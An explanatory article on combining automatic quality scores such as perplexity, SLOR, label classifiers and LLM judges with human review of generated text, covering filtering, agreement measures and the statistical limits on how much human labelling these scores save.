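# Limits of Combining Automatic Quality Scores with Human Review of Generated Text

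## What the scores measure and how they direct human review

An automatic quality score is a program's numerical estimate of how good a text is, such as whether it is grammatical, reads naturally or fits the label that comes with it. Developers use these scores because programs now write many of the examples used to train and test language software, and no team can read them all. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a project in which a person took four to five minutes to edit and verify a single example, at a cost of about $0.80. At that pace, 100,000 examples would take more than 6,600 hours.

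People read only some of the texts, and the scores determine which ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual stages before human review: programs remove near-duplicates, discard text to which a reference model assigns low probability, check the format, and keep only text that another model rates highly. The scores that take the least computation measure wording, but the most harmful errors are often in the meaning or the label.

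### Four properties that come apart

A generated text is one that a program has written from scratch or made by altering an existing text. It is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) describes a fluent text as one that flows, with nothing that makes the reader stop. Preserved meaning applies when the program started from an existing text, and requires the new version to have the same content as the old. Label correctness requires the text to actually have the label, meaning the answer or category, that its makers intended.

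Suppose a program takes "I do not like the movie", whose intended label is "negative", rewrites it four times and copies the label to each rewrite.

| Rewritten sentence | Grammatical | Fluent | Same meaning | "Negative" still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I do like the movie | yes | yes | no | no |
| Movie I not like it, is no good for me | no | no | yes | yes |
| The movie is a thing the liking of which I do not do | yes | no | yes | yes |
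| I do not like the cinema | yes | yes | no | yes |

The first rewrite, which only drops "not", comes from *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a method for scoring machine-made test sentences. It would pass any check of grammar or fluency, but its label is wrong. A classifier trained on it would learn to treat liking a film as negative. Used as a test, it would report an error when a sentiment program correctly answers "positive", which testers call a false alarm. The second rewrite has the right label but is in broken English, so a strict grammar filter would throw away a usable example.

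Whether a change of meaning makes the label wrong depends on the task. Huang and colleagues alter "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" so that the speaker watches the movie at a cinema. The sentiment is still positive. But if the task is to decide whether the sentence supports or contradicts "I went out for the movie", the correct label changes from contradiction to support. A score computed from the altered sentence alone cannot reflect that change.

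In practice too, a text can do well on one of these properties and poorly on another. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods of minimally rewriting a text so that a classifier changes its answer. The methods built on large language models produced natural, plausible text but often failed to change the answer. Some of those failures may be classifier errors, since a classifier can miss a real change of sentiment. Even so, the naturalness of a rewrite did not show whether it had changed the classifier's answer.

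Researchers have not always used names for text qualities consistently. Belz and colleagues compared three papers that all reported "fluency". One barely defined it, another in effect rated grammar, and the third combined grammar with logic. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had two annotators examine 183 mentions of automatic metrics in 50 papers on text generation. Only 21 to 36% of the mentions stated which quality the metric was supposed to measure. A score's name is therefore weak evidence of what it measures, and it is safer to check how the score is produced.

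### Where the numbers come from

A grammaticality score can come from a rule-based grammar checker, which compares a text with a set of error patterns and lists the matches. Counting errors per hundred words turns the list into a rough score. Huang and colleagues decided against grammar checkers because these tools give no graded result and miss sentences that contain no error but that nobody would write. An acceptability classifier is more flexible. It learns from sentences that people have marked acceptable or unacceptable, such as those in the English collection CoLA, and returns the probability that a new sentence is acceptable. Both tools would correctly give "I do like the movie" a top score.

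Fluency scores usually rest on perplexity, a measure of how surprised a language model is by a text. The model reads from left to right and assigns each word a probability given the words before it. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A lower value means a more expected text. A perplexity of 10 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Here are three four-word sentences with invented probabilities:

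| Sentence | Probability of each word in turn | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was dull | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| The movie was great | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.16 | 0.0016 | 5 |
| The movie was soporific | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.000016 | 0.00000016 | 50 |

For the first row the calculation is 0.0001 to the power −1/4, which is 10. If the intended label is "negative", the one sentence with the wrong label has the best perplexity of the three, and the most apt word has the worst. (Models such as BERT, which read a sentence in both directions, need a variant: the program hides each word in turn and records the probability the model gives it from the words on either side.)

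Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of grammaticality. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) trace a sentence's probability to how likely people are to want to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. The first factor can outweigh the second. For example, people mostly talk about one moon, and the language model GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge". A common adjustment is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which subtracts the log of each word's general frequency from the log of its probability in context and averages the results, so that a sentence is not penalized merely for containing a rare word such as "soporific". A demanding test of any grammaticality score would compare improbable but grammatical sentences with probable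 but ungrammatical ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) builds such test sets, drawing the ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth.

A label-alignment score is the probability that a classifier trained for the task assigns to the intended label. If "I do like the movie" was meant to be negative, a competent sentiment classifier might give "negative" a probability of 0.02, which exposes the error that perplexity missed. Applied to a collection, the same check gives what researchers on rewritten texts call validity, the share of texts for which the checker's answer matches the intended label. Wang and colleagues found that the checker may be a person, a fine-tuned model or a vote among several models, so two validity figures may not be equally trustworthy. They also describe the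 common practice of deleting every text on which a leading classifier disagrees with the intended label. This removes mislabelled texts, but also correctly labelled ones that the classifier misclassified, which are often the texts a tester most wants.

The newest of these instruments is the LLM judge, a large language model that receives the text and a written criterion and returns a grade or a label. What it measures depends heavily on how the criterion is worded. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reproduces several descriptions of fluency for use in such prompts. The shortest asks only whether the text is fluent. A longer one covers grammar, repetition, common usage and clarity of meaning, and a third adds a scale on which 5 means an entirely fluent text and 1 means meaningless fragments. A grade of 3 under the longer wordings could reflect any of several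 faults. Prompting for label and quality separately avoids some of this ambiguity. The records behind *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of generated examples for African languages, keep judged label correctness and quality in separate fields. The study calls these judgments "automatic audit signals" and states that they are not human annotation, although the word "audit" can easily suggest human review.

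The use of LLM judges has grown faster than the evidence for them. Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared the LLM judge with human evaluators.

### Four ways of joining scores to human review

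The simplest arrangement is to filter and then audit. Developers choose a threshold, a program discards every text that fails it, and people read a random audit sample of the remaining texts to judge their quality. Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off between removing bad texts and keeping good ones. For *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated training text in Indian languages, the developers measured perplexity on a set of clean, high-quality texts and put the cut-off for each language at the 80th percentile, which rejects a fifth of those texts. After inspecting results by hand, they loosened the cut-off for languages in which it was flagging too much good writing. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) also recommends having people check a sample, to keep thresholds in line with whether the meaning is actually correct.

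The source of an audit's sample limits what the audit can show. In *QUEST* (2026), a paper on synthetic tasks for research agents, people checked 100 randomly chosen tasks of each of two kinds, and between 96 and 100% passed on the reported criteria. A single failure in 100 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. All the tasks came from the final dataset, so the audit describes the tasks the filters kept and provides no information about those they removed.

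*PADMÉ* (2026) ran machine-labelled pairs of agent transcripts through two filters in succession and compared the labels of both the kept and rejected pairs with a majority vote of people. The share of valid labels rose from 73.3% before filtering to 84.6% after. The first filter rejected 36 pairs, of which 22 had invalid labels and 14 had valid ones. The second rejected ten, of which eight had valid labels, about the same rate as among the pairs it kept. Ten is a small sample, but this suggests that the second filter was discarding pairs almost at random, which an audit of only the kept pairs would not have revealed.

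Wang and colleagues point out that generators that use GPT-2 to filter out nonsensical sentences tend to get better fluency scores than those that don't filter. If developers select sentences using a score and then report that same score as evidence of quality, part of the result comes from the selection itself.

Ranking the review queue serves another purpose, which is to find as many bad texts as possible in the hours available. Reviewers start with the worst-scoring text and work upward until time runs out. Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts have wrong labels, and reviewers find 200 of them by reading the 500 lowest-scoring texts. That is eight times as many as the 25 or so they would have found by reading 500 texts at random. But the 40% error rate in the queue is not an estimate of the rate in the whole collection, which is 5%, and 300 errors remain among the unread texts. A random sample would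 find fewer errors but give a good estimate of the overall rate. With a scored dataset, it is easy to confuse finding bad items with estimating how many there are.

Reviewers can also focus on the texts whose verdicts would teach them most. A text whose intended label gets a probability of 0.02 is almost certainly wrong, so a reviewer learns little by confirming it. A text at 0.5, or one on which two label checks disagree, could be right or wrong, and a human verdict on it helps to retrain a classifier or move a threshold. Because this method deliberately over-represents hard cases, the error rate among the reviewed texts is again not an estimate of the overall rate.

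The fourth method uses a human-labelled sample to correct an automatic average, such as the share of texts an LLM judge accepts. It estimates the quality of the whole collection but does not identify individual bad texts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how to make this correction when people have measured how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects texts. Since raw and corrected averages can differ widely, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which one they are reporting.

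### How to tell whether a score works

Each of these methods needs a score that agrees with people in some respect, and the measures of agreement are not interchangeable. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line. Item-level correlation compares automatic and human scores text by text. System-level correlation first averages the scores of each text-producing system and then compares the averages. Three generators with two texts each are enough to show how far the two can diverge:

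| Generator | Human ratings | Automatic scores | Averages (human, automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 4, 4 |

The system-level correlation is 1, and the correlation across the six texts is −0.2. Such a score would pick the best generator every time but would do worse than chance as a filter, because a filter acts on single texts.

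Precision and recall describe a filter at one fixed threshold. Suppose 20 of 100 texts have wrong labels and a filter flags 25 texts, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are wrong, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of wrong texts that it flags, is 15/20, or 0.75. Both figures change if one counts the accepted texts instead, as *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) does in comparing an automatic label check with human judgment on 2,482 decisions. Precision was 0.88, meaning that people agreed with 88% of the labels the check accepted. Recall was 0.69, so the check rejected nearly a third of the labels that people considered faithful.

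The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a score separates good texts from bad ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of good texts accepted against the share of bad texts accepted as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen good text outscores a randomly chosen bad one. If two good texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the good text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5. Hu and colleagues tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences using raw probability, average log probability per word piece (in effect perplexity), SLOR and two other variants, with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. No AUC exceeded 0.75, although the same models scored the correct sentence higher about 80% of the time when comparing two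 nearly identical sentences. This is a problem for perplexity filters, which apply one cut-off to sentences with widely varying content.

Average precision suits a ranked queue. Suppose a reviewer reads four texts, starting with the lowest score, and they turn out to be bad, good, bad and good. Precision is the share of texts read so far that are bad, so it is 1 at the first bad text and two out of three, or 0.67, at the second. Average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83. A random order gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of bad texts in the collection, so a score of 0.5 is poor if half the texts are bad but excellent if only one in twenty is.

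All these measures use the human verdict as the standard, but people judge the same text differently. This spread is called annotator variance, and raw agreement can hide it. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 labels and give the same verdict on 86. If each had approved 90% at random, they would still agree on 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is low. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more reviewers, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing verdicts and graded scales. These statistics can also compare a program with people. The label check in the educational benchmark had an accuracy of 78% but a kappa of 0.56, conventionally called "moderate".

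## How much human labour a score can save in theory

Combining automatic scores with a sample of human ratings can give a reliable average from fewer ratings than human review alone. Statisticians can calculate how many ratings a given score can save, and the saving is often small for scores of the quality researchers have measured.

### Correcting a human average with a free score

Suppose people rate 100 texts drawn at random from 10,000 and give them an average of 4.00 out of 5. A program has scored all 10,000 texts, and its average score is 0.70 for the whole collection but 0.74 for the 100 texts that people read. The sample was slightly better than the collection, so the human average is probably a little high. If ratings tend to rise by 2 points for every 1-point rise in the score, the correction is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, and the better estimate is 4.00 − 0.08 = 3.92.

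Statisticians call the score in this calculation a control variate. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the idea to generated text and worked out what it can save. They separate two reasons why human ratings vary. Let f(z) be the average rating that text z would get from an unlimited number of people. Texts differ in quality, so f has a variance across texts, σf². One person's rating of a text also differs from f(z), and the average variance of that difference is σa², the annotator variance. If people give n ratings, each to a randomly chosen text, the variance of their average is

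(σf² + σa²) / n

Next, rescale the automatic score g so that across the whole collection it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and subtract α × g from each rating before averaging. Because g averages 0, this does not change the expected result, whatever the value of α. Even a useless score cannot bias the estimate. The variance of one corrected rating is

σf² + σa² + α² − 2α × Cov(f, g)

where Cov(f, g), the covariance, measures how far f and g rise and fall together. The expression is smallest when α equals the covariance, which is the same as ρσf, where ρ is the correlation between the score and f. Substituting that value gives the variance of the corrected average:

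(σf²(1 − ρ²) + σa²) / n

The score therefore removes a share ρ² of the variance that comes from differences between texts, and none of the variance that comes from differences between people. Dividing the old variance by the new one, and writing γ for σa²/σf², gives what Chaganty and colleagues call the data efficiency:

data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

An efficiency of 1.25 means that 100 human ratings combined with the automatic score give the same precision as 125 ratings alone, so a team needs 20% fewer ratings.

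The ρ in this formula is an item-level correlation, so a high system-level correlation does not raise the efficiency. On a question-answering task, Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a score based on word overlap with a reference answer, ranked whole systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgment on the individual answers of one system was only 0.31. With the γ of 0.95 they measured for that task, the formula gives an efficiency of 1.05.

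In the formula, ρ is the score's correlation with the average verdict of many people. A team that compares the score with single ratings will get a lower correlation, r, because each rating contains one person's noise. The two are related by r² = ρ²/(1 + γ), so the efficiency can also be written as 1/(1 − r²), which is the form most later papers use.

### Why annotator variance limits the saving

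The table shows the data efficiency for several correlations and levels of annotator variance. Chaganty and colleagues measured the variances 0.36, 1.00 and 1.23 when people edited news summaries, rated their overall quality and rated their fluency, respectively.

| Correlation ρ | No annotator noise (γ = 0) | Editing (γ = 0.36) | Overall quality (γ = 1.00) | Fluency (γ = 1.23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
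| 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 0.707 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 2.47 | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 3.78 | 2.00 | 1.81 |

With γ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the efficiency is 2/1.75, or about 1.14, so a job that needed 200 ratings now needs 175. Halving the number of ratings requires a correlation of about 0.71 even if annotators are perfectly consistent. For fluency ratings, where γ = 1.23, no score can halve the number, because even a perfect score would only reach an efficiency of 2.23/1.23, or about 1.81. A perfect score would place every text correctly relative to the others, but it would not show the overall level of the ratings. Estimating that level still requires human ratings, which are noisy.

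Asking several people to rate each text does not overcome this limit. Three ratings per text reduce the noise in each text's average, but for the same total number of ratings, people cover only a third as many texts. According to the variance formulas, rating a new text reduces the variance more than rating the same text again.

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 human judgments of news summaries and answers to questions, using three word-overlap scores and one based on sentence similarity. The efficiency ranged from about 1.08 to 1.15, a saving of 7 to 13%. In simulations, it rose to between 1.42 and 1.69 with noiseless annotators and the existing scores, and to between 2.38 and 7.25 with a perfect score and the existing annotators. The 7.25 is well above the 3.78 that the formula allows for even their least noisy task, probably because they built the "perfect" score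 by averaging the same two or three ratings it was then used to predict.

Changing what people do can lower γ. When annotators corrected summaries and researchers measured how much of the text had changed, γ was about a third of its value for ratings of overall quality. Requiring edits also made the same people's ratings more consistent. But an edited summary cost about $0.40, against $0.15 for a rated one. The variance per judgment, relative to the variance in quality between texts, is 1.36 for editing and 2.00 for rating. The cost of a given precision is therefore proportional to 0.40 × 1.36 = 0.54 for editing and 0.15 × 2.00 = 0.30 for rating. At those prices editing is more expensive, and it only breaks even if the automatic score is almost perfect. Editing also measures how much work a text needs, which is slightly different from overall quality, so the choice should depend on what the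 team wants to know.

### What the optimality theorem rules out

Chaganty and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no other unbiased estimator built from the ratings and the scores has a lower worst-case variance for given values of σf², σa² and ρ. A different formula therefore can't be relied on to improve on the 7 to 13% saving, because any that does better on some datasets must do worse on others with the same three values.

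The proof assumes that people rate randomly chosen texts and that their errors are independent. In practice, one harsh annotator may rate hundreds of texts, and modelling each annotator's habits might recover some precision. The proof also assumes that the average automatic score over the whole collection is known, which requires scoring many more texts than people rate. If the program scores only the texts that people rate, the plain human average is already the best estimate, because there is no way to tell whether the sample was better or worse than the rest. The theorem covers only unbiased estimators and a fixed number of ratings.

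Relaxing that last condition can save more labour than the score does. In *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of text-producing systems and stopped collecting human judgments on a pair once the difference was clear. On average across chatbots, summaries and translations, this procedure needed 43% of the usual annotations without automatic scores, about 40% with them, and 38% with a simulated ideal score. Most of the saving therefore came from stopping early on easy comparisons.

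### When the judge is no better than what it judges

Those experiments used older scores, and an LLM judge can correlate much better with human verdicts. Researchers usually correct the judge's averages with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which for this purpose is equivalent to the control-variates method. In its simplest form, PPI takes the judge's average over the large collection and adds the average human verdict minus the average judge verdict on the human-labelled sample. If the judge accepts 84% of 10,000 texts, and on a random sample of 200 it accepts 82% and people accept 88%, the estimate is 84 + 6 = 90%. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it predicts human verdicts poorly. With the best weight, the PPI estimate never has higher variance than an estimate from the human labels alone.

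Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much such corrections can save when a judge marks another model's answers right or wrong. They show that for yes-or-no verdicts, tuned PPI has the lowest variance on every dataset of any unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box. Their main theorem shows that if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model being judged is right, the squared correlation r² between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is at most 0.5. Since the efficiency is at most 1/(1 − r²), the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many texts it marks.

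The same algebra applies to a label check on generated data, with the share of correctly labelled texts in place of the model's accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 texts have the right label and the check agrees with people on 900 of the 1,000. How much it saves depends on the kind of errors it makes:

| The check's 100 errors | Squared correlation r² | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|
| All are good texts that it rejects | 0.44 | 1.80 |
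| Half are good texts rejected, half bad texts accepted | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| All are bad texts that it accepts | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the check accepts every text, so the team learns nothing from it, yet it agrees with people 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that for any agreement rate from 50% up to just under 100%, there are cases in which the judge saves no human labels. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge will save work, especially when nearly all the texts are good.

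The limit was hard to reach in the experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best possible factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 compared chatbot replies. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor in every case, to slightly above two for a model 5 percentage points less accurate than the judge.

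The bound does not apply to judges that are more accurate than the model they judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit is a factor of 20. Such judges are most plausible where checking is much easier than producing, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised checker. The bound also does not apply if a dataset has so many bad texts that the bound's condition fails, but savings can still be modest. For example, the precision and recall of the label check in the educational benchmark imply an r² of about 0.34, so with a correction, each human label would be worth about 1.5 labels used without the scores.

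### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Another way to correct a judge's average is to measure its two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good texts that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good texts, the judge will accept

(sensitivity × θ) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

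θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of the texts in a dataset where 50% are good, and 84% in one where 90% are good. These acceptance rates overstate the share of good texts in the worse dataset and understate it in the better one, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. The formula recovers both true shares from these rates.

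In practice the two rates are estimates from texts that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues therefore asked when the corrected judge gives a more precise answer than simply averaging those human labels. They assume that the judge reads an unlimited number of texts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, and the human-labelled sample is large, the result depends on the share of good texts as follows:

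| Sensitivity and specificity | The corrected judge is more precise if the share of good texts is |
|---|---|
| 85% | never |
| 90% | between 17 and 83% |
| 95% | between 6 and 94% |
| 98% | between 2 and 98% |

The share of correct labels in a filtered dataset is often high. If it is 95%, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 96% before this correction reduces the human labelling needed. Lee and colleagues tested seven recent LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge's success on one task therefore doesn't show that it will save labour on another.

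These thresholds are specific to this correction, and PPI can do better with the same labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI has strictly lower variance in large samples.

When a judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity and 95% of the texts are good, each human label used with tuned PPI is worth about 1.34 labels in a plain human average. The sensitivity and specificity correction, with labels drawn at random in the same way, needs about three times as many labels as the plain average to reach the same precision.

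The older correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, has an advantage when the human labels come from a different batch of texts. Suppose the judge above, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, was measured on a batch in which half the texts were good, and is then used on a new batch in which 90% are good. It accepts 84% of the new batch. PPI subtracts the 10 points by which the judge overestimated the share of good texts in the old batch, giving 74%. The older correction gives the correct 90%, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both batches, which may not hold if a new generator makes subtler mistakes.

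Uncertainty about the error rates is a particular problem when a team wants to show that a dataset meets a standard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 5% wrong labels, and an automatic check flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. In a dataset exactly at the limit, the check would flag 13.5% of texts. If the team knew both rates exactly, ran the check on 10,000 texts and accepted a 5% risk of passing a dataset at the limit, the dataset would pass with fewer than about 12.9% flagged. If the team instead estimated the rates from 100 human labels, 95 on right labels and five on wrong ones, the cut-off would drop to about 8.4%. Even a flawless dataset would usually fail, since the check flags 10% of right labels. It would be easier to pass a test in which people read 100 random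 texts, without the automatic check, and find at most one wrong label.

Feng and colleagues call the difference between using known and estimated error rates the "oracle gap", and every practical method they compared did worse than the version with known rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the problem by allowing some bias in the estimate. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all texts alike. A version that also grouped texts by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, which is also when a wrong range would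 do the most harm.

### How many human labels to collect

Teams can use the same mathematics to plan a study. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of human ratings, n*, that a study would need without a judge. If the judge rates N texts and people rate a random n of them, the two designs are equally precise when

N/n = 1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)

where R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge. For a study that would need 200 human ratings, with an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 texts rated by the judge, the formula gives 65 human ratings. With unlimited judge ratings the number would fall only to 60, because it can never go below n* × (1 − R²). At an R² of 0.1, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces a requirement of 95 human ratings to 92, for a study that would otherwise need 100.

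The plan is sensitive to R², which has to be estimated from earlier data. If a pilot study suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, those 65 ratings are equivalent to about 126 instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R². The formula also uses human ratings as the standard, so it doesn't protect against unreliable raters.

If a judge is more reliable on some kinds of text than others, people should rate more of the texts it handles badly. Kim gives an example with 500 texts at an R² of 0.8 and 500 at 0.3. Rating 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, for a total of 94, is as good as 200 ratings without a judge. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 ratings. The largest reduction Kim found from allocating ratings this way was 12.9%. Unlike a review queue that takes the worst-scoring texts, this method still requires people to choose texts at random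 within each kind and to account for the different sampling rates in the analysis.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to turn the theory into rules of thumb. A judge is worth using if its squared correlation is at least about 0.4, and not worth using below 0.2. At about 0.4, each human label was as informative on average as 1.57 labels would be without a judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison and sets 15 as the minimum. These must be separate from any labels used to improve the judge's prompt, because a judge looks more accurate than it is on labels it was tuned on.

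Scores need correcting even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations on rating scales, uncorrected judges most often produced false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers commonly call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error but a slight bias produces precise but wrong results. In a constructed example, new instructions improved a program's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge favoured longer text. Its agreement with people was 0.83, yet its raw scores showed a difference of −0.08. Correcting them with 15 human labels per version gave an estimate of 1.43.

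### A precise average does not certify a text

All these methods correct an average without finding out which texts are wrong. Take again the check that flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones, and run it on 10,000 texts of which 500 have wrong labels:

| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Passed | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

With enough human labels, a team could measure the overall share of wrong labels, 5%, almost exactly. It would still not know which 100 of the 8,650 passed texts had wrong labels, and 70% of the flagged texts would have correct ones. The error rates imply that a passed text has about a 1.2% chance of a wrong label and a flagged text about 30%, but these are averages within each group. If the 100 missed errors all involve dropped negations, the risk for a passed text containing a negation could be far above 1.2%,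 and a corrected average for the whole collection would not show this.

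## How well fluency scores agree with human ratings

The amount of human labour a fluency score can save depends on the square of its correlation with human ratings, and that correlation is usually modest. The correlation can also be misleading, because it shrinks when nearly all the texts are good, even if the score is as accurate as before. Some validation methods also give a score credit for detecting minor style errors while it misses errors of meaning.

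### From parsers to SLOR

Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE mix fluency with faithfulness to the content, and they need a reference text written by a person. In *GLEU*, Mutton, Dras and colleagues (2007) looked for a score of fluency alone that needed no reference. They pointed out that using the probability a language model gives to a sentence would be circular. Text generators use language models too, so scoring a generator's sentences with its own model only confirms that they fit that model. When two generators use different models, it is unclear which model would score both fairly.

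Mutton and colleagues scored a sentence's fluency by measuring how badly parsers, programs that work out grammatical structure, failed on it. One parser returns fragments when it cannot connect all the words, so "Everybody likes big cakes do" becomes "Everybody likes big cakes" and "do". Another deletes words until it can analyse the rest. The researchers used news text to make 24-word sentences of very different quality. Some were intact, and others were joined from snippets of eight, four or two words, or from single words. Twenty native speakers rated 50 of these sentences.

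The best single parser measure correlated at 0.34 with the human ratings. GLEU, a classifier that combined four such measures, reached 0.40. Correlations between pairs of judges averaged 0.70, and the lowest was 0.47. The sample was small, at fifty sentences, and the task was easier because the material ranged from real journalism to near-gibberish, a much wider range than modern generators produce.

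Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, went back to language models and tested SLOR, the frequency-adjusted score. For a sentence S of |S| words,

SLOR(S) = (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)) / |S|

Here p_M(S) is the probability the language model gives the sentence, and p_u(S) is the product of the words' general frequencies, ignoring context. Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so without the division by length, long sentences would nearly always look worse than short ones. A word lowers the score if it is unlikely only in its position, but not if it is rare everywhere, because then it lowers both logarithms and leaves their difference unchanged.

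Kann and colleagues illustrate this with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which are equally fluent. To put invented numbers on the example, suppose that the first five words have a combined probability of 10⁻⁷ in context and 5 × 10⁻¹³ as isolated words. The results for three possible last words are:

| Last word | Probability in context | General frequency | Perplexity | SLOR |
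|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 32 | 2.69 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 68 | 2.69 |
| is | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.88 |

The France sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in context and 10⁻¹⁶ as isolated words. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 10⁷, is 16.1, and dividing by six words gives a SLOR of 2.69. The perplexity of the Tuvalu sentence is about halfway between those of the France sentence and the broken one, while under SLOR the France and Tuvalu sentences get similar scores and only the broken sentence scores lower. The France sentence still scores 2.69 if it is false because the man comes from Tuvalu.

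Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 outputs from four programs that shorten text. Three to five people had rated each output's fluency on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Score | References needed | Correlation with human fluency ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 0.325 |
| Average log probability per word | none | 0.403 |
| SLOR | none | 0.454 |
| ROUGE-L | one | 0.406 |
| ROUGE-L | three to five | 0.429 |

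The scores in the first two rows put the sentences in the same order, because perplexity is a simple transformation of the average log probability, so they would work identically as filters. Their correlations differ because correlation measures how well points fit a straight line, and perplexity spreads out the scores of the worst-scoring sentences. More than half of SLOR's advantage over perplexity comes from taking a logarithm. The rest, the rise from 0.403 to 0.454, comes from correcting for rare words.

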